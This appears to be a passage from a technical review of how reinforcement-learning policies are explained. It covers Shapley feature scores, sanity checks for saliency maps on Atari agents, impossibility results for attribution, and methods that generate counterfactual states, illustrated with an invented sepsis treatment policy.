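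The marginal approach fills in each unknown feature without regard to the known ones. Learning that the heart rate is 110 leaves the expected pressure term at 0.25, so heart rate scores 0 and pressure scores 0.25. The conditional approach fills in only values consistent with the known features. A heart rate of 110 then implies a pressure of 60, which raises the expected term to 0.5, so heart rate and pressure each score 0.125.

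The marginal approach gives any unused feature a score of 0, but it requires running the policy on patients who don't exist, such as one with a pressure of 65 and a heart rate of 110. A neural network's response to such a patient may be unrelated to its behaviour on real ones. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach for this reason. They add that guaranteeing a score of 0 for unused features matters little in practice, because trained networks tend to use every feature to some extent.

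In an audit, though, conditional scores can be misleading. If a tester wants to know whether the policy uses a patient's postcode, postcode could score highly merely because it correlates with something else the policy uses. Marginal scores are better for that question, provided the tester also checks how many of the invented patients are impossible. Conditional scores are more useful for finding which measurements help predict what the policy will do.

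### Computing cost and current methods

Computing exact Shapley values requires v for every set of features, and each added feature doubles the number of sets. Three features give 8 sets, 16 give 65,536, and 36 give about 69 billion. Each value of v is also an average over states. Beechey and colleagues describe a 4-by-4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as close to the limit of exact computation.

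The usual shortcut is to sample some of the orders at random. This adds noise, which can make equally important features look ranked. In the third row of the table, the true scores are all 1/3. With 10 random orders, the typical error of each score is about 0.15, so a chart might easily show 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With 1,000 orders, the error falls to about 0.015.

Sampling also has to be repeated for every new state. FastSVERL, which Beechey and Şimşek published in late 2025, trains networks instead. One network learns to estimate v when some features are missing. A second learns the Shapley values from those estimates and can then score all the features of a new state in a single pass. On versions of Mastermind with 24, 30 and 36 features, the first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the number of features grew.

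The two researchers could check accuracy only in small games. In one with 8 features and 53 states, the average squared error fell below 0.01. In the large games, nobody can compute the exact values. A low training error for the second network shows only that it reproduces the first network's estimates, which may be wrong. A variant that replaces the first network with one randomly drawn matching state removed this source of error and halved the training time in the small game. If the hospital updates the policy, the explanation networks need further training too.

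For agents that play from images, Qian and colleagues first reduce the number of features. A network compresses stacked Atari frames into 16 numbers, SHAP scores those numbers, and a decision tree or a regression formula learns to imitate the policy. This makes the calculation manageable, but the 16 numbers are not objects on the screen, so a high score for one of them means little to a user until someone works out what it represents.

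*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mainly uses layer-wise relevance propagation rather than blurring. This method traces an output back through the network's layers to the input pixels. It needs one backward pass instead of the hundreds of queries that blurring requires, but it also needs access to the network's weights.

Recent work on sepsis often uses simpler scores that don't come from the policy. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) trains random forests, which are collections of decision trees, to predict the policy's doses. It then shuffles one feature at a time among the patients and measures how much worse the forests predict. The scores describe the forests and average over many patients, so they don't explain one patient's dose. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement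 Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) ranks measurements with XGBoost, another tree-based method, to check the data before evaluating any policy. It also displays the policy's attention weights, which set how strongly the network relies on each input. Only the attention weights come from the policy, but a reader could easily mistake the XGBoost ranking for an explanation of the treatment advice.

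### What a builder must report

No one can interpret a feature score, or reproduce it, without knowing four things:

- **Target.** The score may refer to the probability of an action, a Q-value, the difference between two Q-values, the achieved return or the predicted return. If a second model stands in for the policy, the label should name it.
- **Reference state.** The builder should give the actual values or, if the reference is an average, describe the group of patients and the period it covers.
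- **Correlated features.** The builder should state whether the method fills in unknown features independently or in keeping with the known ones.
- **Number of samples.** The number of orders and of reference patients belongs on the label, along with the resulting error, so that readers can tell a real difference from noise.

A complete label for the first row of the table would be "Shapley values for Q(drug) − Q(fluid), compared with a patient at pressure 65, lactate 2 and 2 litres of fluid; features replaced independently; all six orders computed, so no sampling error."

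## Checking whether a feature ranking describes the policy

A feature ranking can look sensible and still be wrong about the policy. Suppose a hospital display ranked each patient's measurements by how far they were from normal. Doctors might find the ranking convincing, but it would be the same for any policy, including one that picked treatments at random. Builders therefore need checks that involve the policy itself. They can scramble the network's weights and see whether the ranking changes. A more demanding check is to change a highly ranked feature and see whether the policy behaves differently.

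### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency methods on image classifiers in two ways. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and computed a new map after each step. They also trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels, and compared the two networks' maps. If a method's maps hardly change, they cannot be describing what the network learned.

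The plain gradient, which measures how tiny changes to each pixel affect the output, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network but keeps only the positive signals, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even with random weights in every layer, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained model. Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of its scores, but a viewer could still make out the bird in one photograph after the researchers had randomised several more layers.

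*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualifies these results. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. So whether a method fails can depend on the images as well as the method.

A policy learns without labels, so only the weight test carries over directly to reinforcement learning. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, ran it on five methods that hide parts of the screen, using 1,000 states from each of four games. Most passed. The main exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer was random, although that layer most directly affects the choice of action. When the researchers scored only the chosen action instead of summing over all actions,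 the maps depended much more on that layer.

Passing shows only that the scores depend on the weights somehow. A method that turned the true ranking upside down would pass as well.

### Changing the object in the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) began *Exploratory Not Explanatory* with a survey of 90 papers, 11 of which made a total of 46 claims based on saliency maps. Researchers offered 40 of these claims as explanations of an agent's behaviour, but they tested only three of the 46 with further experiments. In one of those three cases, researchers suspected from the maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes. They put an extra pellet beside a familiar route, and the agent went past without eating it. The 43 untested claims include the conclusion that a Pong agent had learned a fixed series of moves.

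Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a claim based on a saliency map in three parts: the object the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and how the agent should behave as a result. They tested three claims on agents playing Breakout and Amidar in Toybox, a set of Atari games whose internal state researchers can edit. Unlike blurring, editing the state produces a screen that could appear in the game. They computed three kinds of map, based on gradients, on blurring, and on masking whole objects.

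In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the bricks at the top. The maps highlighted the area around the tunnel, which fits the popular belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels. The researchers mirrored the wall or shifted it sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it faded when the wall moved left and grew stronger when the wall moved right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the wall did not restore the highlight.

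Amidar is a maze game in which the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. One explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to its usual route. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

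Results for each change to the game were averaged over 50 runs of 1,000 steps. The changes lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the highlighting on the score stayed about the same as in the unaltered game. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting was only 0.04 to 0.27.

Measurements did not support another impression given by the Amidar maps, that they highlighted enemies more strongly as the enemies came near the player. One would expect this pattern from an agent that had learned to avoid enemies. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between an enemy's distance and its highlighting on the object-masking maps ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers deliberately moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations all fell between −0.07 and 0.04.

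Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behaviour, not for explaining it. Their experiments are stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. If the Breakout agent does respond differently to tunnels on the left and right, a faithful map should differ between the two cases. In Amidar, the map was right to highlight the score in one respect, because changing the score affected how well the agent played. But the highlight didn't show which changes would do harm or how the agent used the score, and the explanation depended on both. The evidence also comes from only one training algorithm and two games.

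### Hiding and restoring pixels

Another kind of test doesn't require a person to interpret the map. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual version for policies, which is to remove the features the explanation ranks highest and measure how much worse the agent performs. Removing the low-ranked features should make little difference.

Huber and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel hidden and uncovering 84 at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's estimate for its original action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. They filled the hidden pixels with either black or random values. They tracked both the Q-value and the advantage, which is the action's Q-value minus the agent's estimate for the state as a whole. The table gives the average areas for the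 advantage, which is more closely related to the choice of action. LIME and RISE are general-purpose methods that hide many combinations of regions at once.

| Game | Random fill: best method | Random fill: random map | Black fill: best method | Black fill: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | −0.01 (RISE) | −0.22 | 1.70 (SARFA) | 0.06 |
| Breakout | 0.85 (RISE) | −0.76 | 0.71 (LIME) | 0.07 |
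| Frostbite | 0.38 (blurring) | 0.40 | 1.22 (SARFA) | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 0.87 (LIME) | 0.89 | 0.59 (SARFA) | 0.13 |

With random fill, random maps did slightly better than every real map in two of the games, although the differences were tiny compared with the variation between states. With black fill, SARFA, the method that isolates the chosen action, did best in three games. But SARFA also used black to hide pixels. When the researchers switched it to noise, its Pac-Man result with random fill rose from −0.74 to 1.12, while its results with black fill fell to about the level of a random map. So the test partly measures whether the explanation and the test hide pixels in the same way. No method did well throughout, even after the researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings.

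*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) describes another way such tests fail. If a model is extremely confident, masking even an important feature barely changes its output, so the test result means little. The framework's own score equals 1 minus the relative change in output, so a value near 1 means that masking changed almost nothing, but the paper presents such a value as a sign that the features matter.

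Some papers report a "fidelity" that doesn't test the ranking. Qian and colleagues define it as the share of states in which their simpler imitation picks the same action as the original policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy* (2025) compares importance values with the actual rewards and finds an average error of 5% of the maximum reward. The highest-ranked feature in its example is the gap to the car ahead, but a low error doesn't show that the policy would choose a different strategy if that gap changed.

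Nobody knows the true ranking for a deep network, so all these tests are indirect. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, are working on a system in which the right answer is known. They rebuilt the Atari console in software that gradient-based methods can analyse, and it reproduces 64 games exactly. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which an infinitesimal change in the joystick input does not alter. They knew how the console works, so they could recognise the zero as misleading and correct the method. So far they have explained only the console, not a policy that plays on it, and they don't yet call the system a benchmark.

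### What a score leaves open

A correctly calculated score can still mislead. When the reference patient has a pressure of 60, the first invented patient's pressure scores 0, yet raising it to 75 would switch the recommendation from the drug to fluid. Lactate scores 0.5, but it would have to fall from 3 to 0 to cause the same switch. The scores show how much each feature contributes to the patient's difference from the reference, but they don't show which feature could reverse the decision.

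A reader can learn more with a reference pressure of 65. Pressure then scores 0.5, and the patient is 5 below the reference, so the reader can infer that each point below 65 adds 0.1 to D. This inference is valid only because the formula is linear. A second policy could be identical except for its pressure term, which rises from 0.3 at a pressure of 58 to 0.7 at 62 and then falls to 0 at 65. At 60 the term is still 0.5, so pressure gets the same score. But if the patient's pressure rises to 61, the case for the drug becomes weaker under the first policy and stronger under the second.

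Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such pairs exist very generally. The theorem has four conditions:

- The scores add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output for the reference cases.
- If the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own term.
- The reference cases include values of the feature outside the range that the user is asking about.
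- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any of the ways under consideration within that range, and to follow joined straight lines outside it.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions, and neural networks of moderate size generally meet the last. Now take two possible behaviours near the current value, such as "rises with pressure" and "falls with pressure". For either behaviour, and for any score at all, some model behaves that way and receives that score. A user who has only the scores therefore can't be sure of doing better than chance. The formal statement is

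specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of accepting a true hypothesis about the model, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting a false one. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Deciding by coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the models on which these methods fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the methods could tell if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other methods that look only at nearby values sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. None of the datasets involved a reinforcement-learning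 policy, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about policies, but the theorem applies to any policy network that meets its conditions.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, as the calculation with the reference pressure of 65 illustrates. Gradients are another exception, because they are reliable for sufficiently small changes. The most general solution is to test the model directly. To find out whether a higher pressure would reverse the first patient's recommendation, a tester can run the policy at pressures of 60, 65, 70 and 75, which gives D = 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.

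Direct testing can miss an effect between the chosen values, but Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how likely that is. If the output can't change too steeply, any large effect must cover some minimum share of the range. If that share is a tenth, testing 22 random values has a 90% chance of finding the effect. Varying many features together takes far more queries. In their example with ten pixels, a better than 90% chance of finding an effect takes roughly 20,000 queries. Direct testing is therefore best for a specific question, which someone has to choose first.

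### Correlated features and unrealistic inputs

Correlated features complicate the checks as well as the scores. On the ward where a pressure of 60 always comes with a heart rate of 110, and a pressure of 65 with a heart rate of 80, a retrained policy might replace the pressure term with (heart rate − 80) / 60. The new term is still 0.5 for the low-pressure patients and 0 for the others, so everyone on the ward gets the same recommendation as before. But a faithful ranking would now put heart rate above pressure, so doctors would see a different explanation for the same advice.

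*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a general version of this. When features are correlated, no ranking can simultaneously be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and put every feature in order. For a doctor, it is probably best to give up the full ordering and show pressure and heart rate as tied. An engineer checking one particular network, however, needs to know which of the two it uses.

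To find that out, the engineer has to separate the two features, for example by running the policy on a patient with a pressure of 60 and a heart rate of 80. No one on the ward has that combination, so this test has the same weakness as marginal scores, which also rely on invented patients. Blurred and blacked-out game screens share this weakness. Atrey and colleagues avoided it by using Toybox to edit the state of the game, but hospitals have no equivalent tool. The closest substitute is to search other wards' records for real patients with low pressure and a normal heart rate, perhaps because of a drug that slows the heart. If there are none, the engineer can't tell from real cases which feature the policy uses, and the first such patient to arrive could get unexpected advice.

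### Rankings as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of saliency maps accept that a map proves little on its own but argue that it can suggest what to test. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses them this way. The researchers add up the highlighting on each object over 50 frames, compare groups of agents trained under different conditions, and repeat their main results with other kinds of map. They then test whether the groups' behavior differs as the maps suggest.

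In Breakout, the maps for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their highlighting on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. This suggested that the DQN and QR-DQN agents' scores would fall more if the bricks looked different. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, those agents' scores fell almost to zero, while the others played about as well as before. Altering the score display and the wall above the bricks, which the maps hardly highlighted, made no measurable difference to any group. Scores in the unaltered game would not have revealed this weakness, since the QR-DQN, A2C and PPO agents all scored around 400.

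In a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward, the maps showed that agents still attended somewhat to that ball. In a separate test where an agent could reach only one of the two balls, these agents sometimes went for the unrewarded one.

These predictions could have failed, which makes them better evidence than an explanation given after looking at a map. They concern groups of agents, though, not single decisions. A tester can apply the same approach to one patient by writing down what the ranking implies before altering the record and running the policy again. Olson and colleagues cite both the randomisation tests and the experiments by Atrey and colleagues before proposing counterfactual states.

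## Generating a state in which the policy would act differently

A tester who runs the policy at pressures of 60, 65, 70 and 75 has decided in advance which feature to change. A search for a counterfactual state starts from the action instead. The user names the action they expected, and an algorithm looks for the smallest change to the state that would make the policy choose it. With s for the actual state, s′ for the altered one, π for the policy and a′ for the desired action, the problem is

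minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′

where d measures how far apart two states are. If any other action will do, the condition becomes π(s′) ≠ π(s). The invented policy needs only school algebra. Game screens have tens of thousands of pixel values, and the networks that researchers built to alter them often produced screens that did not meet the condition at all.

### The smallest change for the invented patients

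For the first invented patient, D is 1.5, and the recommendation switches from the drug to fluid once D falls to 0. The last column of the table shows each change divided by the feature's typical variation between patients on an imaginary ward, which is 10 for pressure, 1 for lactate and 0.5 litres for fluid.

| Feature changed | Actual value | Value that switches the policy to fluid | Change | Scaled change |
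|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 60 | 75 or more | +15 | 1.5 |
| Lactate | 3 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Fluid given | 2.5 | 1 or less | −1.5 | 3 |

No living patient has a lactate of 0, so in practice lactate alone can't reverse this recommendation. For the second patient (pressure 62, lactate 2, 1.5 litres), the policy recommends fluid and would switch to the drug if D rose above 0. A pressure below 60, a lactate above 2.4 or more than 1.7 litres of fluid would be enough.

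The choice of d determines which of the first patient's three changes is the smallest. In raw numbers, it is the 1.5 litres of fluid, but only because the record uses litres. In millilitres, the same change would be 1,500. After scaling, the change in pressure is the smallest.

Changing several features together can give a different answer, depending on how d combines the changes. If d is the sum of the scaled changes, raising the pressure to 75 is still best, with a distance of 1.5. If d is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the nearest state has a pressure of 70, a lactate of 2.5 and 2.25 litres given. D is then −0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0, and the distance is 1.22. This state is closer to the patient's, but the doctor has three changes to think about instead of one. A designer often has to choose between a smaller overall change and fewer changed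 features. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls the extent of the change proximity and the number of features changed sparsity.

### Searching outwards step by step

When each feature has only a few possible values, a program can find the nearest counterfactual state exactly. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) starts at the actual state and queries the policy on every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on. A step changes a numeric feature by one unit or swaps one category for another. The first states found in which the policy acts differently are the nearest ones. The method doesn't need access to the policy's weights, and its answers are always true of the policy because it runs the policy to get them.

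Suppose a step is 5 for pressure, 0.5 for lactate and 0.25 litres for fluid. The search then finds the pressure of 75 after three steps and at most 63 queries. If the fluid step is 0.5 litres instead, four states tie at three steps. One has a pressure of 70 and 2 litres given, and another has the original pressure and 1 litre. The person who sets the step sizes therefore partly decides the explanation.

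The number of queries grows quickly with the number of features. With 38 features that can each go up or down, 76,153 states lie within three steps. Elashkin and Grumberg tested their method on small grid games, including Taxi, which has 500 states. In Taxi, the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination.

The search also records every state it can reach without the action changing, which shows how stable the decision is. When the trained taxi chose to pick up a passenger on its own square, this region had only three states, differing only in the destination. Moving the taxi one square changed the action, as it should. When the trained taxi was driving south towards a passenger, the region had 125 states. Halfway through training, the agent had wrongly driven north from the same position, and any single step changed its action. A small region is therefore a good sign for a pick-up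 but a bad sign for ordinary driving.

### Turning the condition into a penalty

With too many states to query, most methods replace the strict condition with a penalty. Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, give the standard formula from work on classifiers, which in the notation used here is

minimise −log p(a′ | s′) + k × d(s, s′)²

The first term falls as the policy gives the desired action a higher probability p, and k sets the penalty for moving away from the actual state. Deshmukh and colleagues apply the idea to the policy rather than the state, looking for the smallest policy change that would reach a chosen return.

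The penalty makes the search easier, but the action is no longer guaranteed to change. For the first patient, with the straight-line distance and D converted into a probability, fluid starts at 18%. If k is 1, the search ends at a pressure of 63.6, a lactate of 2.82 and 2.41 litres. The probability of fluid rises to 28%, but D is still 0.96 and the policy still recommends the drug. The search reaches a state in which the policy recommends fluid only if k is 0.25 or less.

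*CounterFlowNet* (2026), a method for explaining classifiers, multiplies its scores for validity, proximity, plausibility and sparsity instead of adding them. A state that scores zero on any of the four scores zero overall, so proximity can't make up for a complete failure to change the output. The validity score rises gradually, because a pass-or-fail score would give the search no feedback on whether it was getting closer to changing the output.

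### Retrieving a frame from recorded play

For images, the simplest approach is to retrieve a frame rather than generate one. It searches recordings of the agent's play for frames in which the agent chose the desired action, and returns the one most similar to the current frame. The result is always a real frame, and the agent did take that action in it. Olson and colleagues used this nearest-neighbour retrieval in 2021 as a baseline for their own method.

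The closest recorded frame may still be far from the current one. In the hospital example, the most similar patient for whom the policy recommended fluid might have had a pressure of 74, a lactate of 1.5 and 2 litres given. D for that patient is −1.15, so the policy does recommend fluid. But all three features differ from the current patient's, so the doctor can't tell that the change in pressure alone would almost have been enough to change the recommendation.

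### Olson's method: redrawing the frame

*Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version of a method that generates a new frame. The method treats the agent's network as two parts. The first, A, condenses the latest frames into 256 numbers, called z, and the second, π, turns z into a probability for each action. The researchers kept the agent fixed and trained five more networks around it.

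An encoder, E, condenses the frame into 16 numbers that should describe everything in the scene except what bears on the choice of action. To keep that information out, a discriminator learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from the 16 numbers, while the encoder learns to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. A generator, G, learns to redraw the original frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. Without the discriminator, the generator could redraw the frame from the 16 numbers alone, and changing the probabilities would not change its output.

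The last addition is a Wasserstein autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress z into 128 numbers, z_w, and reconstruct z from them. The search for a counterfactual is over values of z_w. Ordinary autoencoders leave gaps between the points they have learned, and a search that ends in a gap produces an unrealistic frame. Training a Wasserstein autoencoder reduces these gaps and keeps similar situations close together.

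The original problem is to find the point nearest to the current one at which the agent's most probable action is a′. Olson and colleagues relax it to

minimise ‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′))

Here E_w and D_w are the autoencoder's condensing and expanding halves. The first term is the squared distance from the current situation. The second is −0.22 when the desired action has a probability of 20% and −2.30 when it has 90%, so minimising it raises that action's probability. The program moves z_w in small steps that lower the total. It then converts the result into action probabilities and passes them to the generator along with the encoder's description of the original frame. The frame could look wrong if the generator were simply given a probability of 100% for the desired action, because the agent may never produce such a set of probabilities.

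The weak point is that the search tests the desired action only on z_w, and the procedure never runs the policy on the finished frame that the user will see.

Some of the generated frames were informative. In one from Seaquest, a submarine game, a new enemy appeared on the left and the agent turned round and fired. Another Seaquest frame contained two submarines, although the player has only one. Saulières's survey reproduces a Ms. Pac-Man frame generated by this method in which the agent supposedly moves left, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing.

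For the 2021 paper, Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate how real game frames looked, from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, the method's frames 4.00, and frames from a cut-down version 1.93. The cut-down version had no encoder, discriminator or autoencoder, and redrew the frame from z alone. The extra networks made the frames look much more convincing. The ratings don't measure whether the agent would have taken the stated action in those frames, and a realistic frame labelled with the wrong action may mislead people more than an obviously broken one.

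### GANterfactual-RL: actions as kinds of image

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) replaced most of this machinery with an existing image-translation network. Such networks can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the background. The method sorted game frames by the action the agent chose in them and treated each group as a separate kind of image. Turning a "left" frame into a "right" frame should then change only what matters to that choice. The network used was StarGAN, which can translate between more than two kinds of image.

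StarGAN trains two networks against each other. The generator receives a frame and a desired action and produces a new frame. The discriminator estimates whether a frame is real and which action the agent would choose in it. The generator learns by minimising

L = L_adv + λ_cls × L_cls + λ_rec × L_rec

where the two λs are weights. L_adv is high when the discriminator can tell the new frame from real ones. L_cls is −log of the probability that the discriminator gives to the desired action, so it is 2.30 at 10% and 0.11 at 90%. For L_rec, the generator translates the new frame back to the original action, and the loss adds up the pixel differences from the frame it started with. This discourages the generator from altering things that it can't restore afterwards.

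The method needs only recorded frames and the actions chosen in them, so it works for any kind of agent. But the policy itself takes no part in the training. The discriminator learns to imitate the policy's choices from real frames, and the generator can learn to produce frames that the discriminator accepts but that would not change the policy's action.

Much of the improvement came from cleaning the data. Recordings of a trained agent repeat the same few routes and contain some actions far more often than others. Huber and colleagues made the agent act at random 20% of the time to reach more varied situations, then discarded the frames in which it did so because the policy hadn't chosen those actions. They also removed duplicates and reduced the common actions to the frequency of the rare ones. For one Ms. Pac-Man agent, the share of successful frames fell from 59% to 45% when training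 skipped these steps.

### How often the altered frame changes the action

The two research groups worked on the same kind of Atari agents, so Huber and colleagues could compare the methods directly. They used three measures:

- Validity is the number of generated frames in which the agent takes the intended action, divided by the number generated.
- Proximity is 1 minus the average change in pixel value, as a fraction of the largest possible change.
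- Sparsity is the share of pixel values that stay exactly the same.

Higher values are better for all three. Some other papers define sparsity as the share that changes, so lower values are better, and readers comparing papers have to check which definition each one uses.

| Agent | Validity: GANterfactual-RL | Validity: Olson | Sparsity: GANterfactual-RL | Sparsity: Olson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
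| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded by the normal score | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, unable to see its own cannon | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Proximity was above 0.99 for both methods with every agent, so it barely distinguishes them. In Ms. Pac-Man, Olson's method changed about two thirds of the pixel values and still scored at least 0.992, because most of the changes were tiny.

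An agent that picked actions at random would take the intended one 20% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, where agents had five actions, and 17% in Space Invaders, where they had six. Olson's method did little better for four of the five agents. Huber and colleagues suggest this is because the desired action enters the method's training only through the condensed numbers, not the finished pixels, and because the training concentrates on removing information about the action from the encoder's description.

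GANterfactual-RL did much better, but 54% of its frames for the survival agent were still wrong about what the policy would do. A doctor would be misled in the same way if a display showed the invented policy recommending fluid at a pressure of 70. D would be 0.5 there, so the policy would still recommend the drug. The doctor would learn the wrong threshold and have no way to notice the mistake.

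A builder can run the policy on each generated state and show only those in which it chooses the desired action, which takes one query per state. This leaves many decisions without an explanation. Trying again doesn't help with GANterfactual-RL, because the same frame and desired action always produce the same result. The system would have to generate a state for a different action or retrieve a recorded frame.

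Even an invalid frame can be informative. GANterfactual-RL tended to move the cannon in frames for the normal Space Invaders agent but not in frames for the agent that couldn't see the cannon. Someone who compares many frames might notice that the cannon never changes and conclude that the agent ignores it, but they still wouldn't know what would change the agent's action in a particular frame.

The validity test has a flaw. The agents take the last four frames as input to detect movement, but GANterfactual-RL generates only one. Huber and colleagues repeated that frame four times to run the policy, so the input contained no movement.

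### SAFE-RL and the limits of validity

*SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) generates all four frames. Its generator also receives a saliency map of the original frames and is penalised for changing pixels outside the highlighted areas. During training, the method runs the new frames through the actual policy, not an imitation of it, to check whether they lead to the desired action. In a motorway simulation, the generator changed an agent's choice from staying in lane to moving right by placing another car ahead of it, which is a sensible reason to change lanes.

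They compared their method with the two older ones on three agents in each of five environments. The table gives the results for one type of agent, DQN, in two of those environments. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

| Environment | Method | Validity | Average pixel change | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Olson | 99.8% | 12.99 | 99% |
| Motorway | GANterfactual-RL | 73.9% | 2.74 | 80% |
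| Motorway | SAFE-RL | 100% | 1.56 | 58% |
| Space Invaders | Olson | 100% | 8.11 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | GANterfactual-RL | 29.6% | 1.23 | 24% |
| Space Invaders | SAFE-RL | 46.0% | 0.82 | 20% |

Olson's method reaches 100% on Space Invaders here, after 18% in the earlier comparison. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the agents differed and Samadi and colleagues searched for the best network sizes. Samadi and colleagues also found that the method produced repeated scenes in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. A generator can achieve perfect validity on questions about moving left by returning the same frame every time, as long as the agent moves left in that frame. Similarly, a display could respond to every question about the invented policy by showing the same patient, whose pressure is 100, whose lactate is 1 and who has had no fluid. The policy recommends fluid for that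 patient, but the answer is useless to a doctor who wants to know about the patient in the bed. Validity is therefore only meaningful alongside a measure of distance.

SAFE-RL made the smallest changes in most of the tests, but its validity was only 39% to 57% across the agents for Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Its reliance on saliency maps is also a risk. If a map misses an object that the policy responds to, the penalty makes the generator less likely to change that object, so the counterfactual also fails to show the object's effect.

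*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) uses importance maps more directly, by deleting the regions that matter most to the chosen action. In Seaquest, deleting a shark changed the action from moving down and firing to moving down and right. The method is quick and easy to understand, but the user can't choose the new action, and deletion can't show that moving the shark slightly would have been enough to change the action.

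### Doses, world models and diffusion

All these methods assume a short list of separate actions. For a policy that sets a dose, almost any change in the patient changes the dose slightly, so "a different action" means very little. Suppose the invented policy gave 0.2 × D units of the drug whenever D is positive. The first patient would get 0.3 units, and a rise in pressure from 60 to 61 would lower that to 0.28. The user has to set a meaningful target, such as half the original dose, which the policy would give at a pressure of 67.5.

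*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) keeps the starting state fixed and changes the actions. For a simulated patient with diabetes, the method searches for a sequence of insulin doses that is close to the original but would have earned a higher reward. This counterfactual outcome shows what better treatment might have looked like, but not what led the policy to its choice.

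Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the state that follows each action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a second network that predicts backwards. The user names the action they expected, the world model predicts the state it would have led to, and the reverse model generates the state that would have come before. Because the reverse model learns from the agent's own experience, the generated state should resemble those in which the agent took that action. But no term in the training objective keeps the generated state close to the actual one or ensures that the policy would choose the expected action there, so a builder would have to check both.

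Diffusion models, which create images by removing noise in many small steps, now produce counterfactual images for classifiers. In reinforcement learning, *Look Back* (2026) uses one to simulate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. It does this to train better policies with fewer interactions, not to explain an existing policy.

### Tables of measurements

Medical policies mostly take numbers as input, and Gajcin and colleagues adapted GANterfactual-RL to numerical data in 2026. They tested it on a policy that moves bicycles between five stations of a simulated hire scheme. The state has 38 features, including the number of bikes at each station and the weather. Training took around 16 hours. The program then returned a counterfactual state for 99% of the 100 states they tested, taking less than a millisecond to produce each one.

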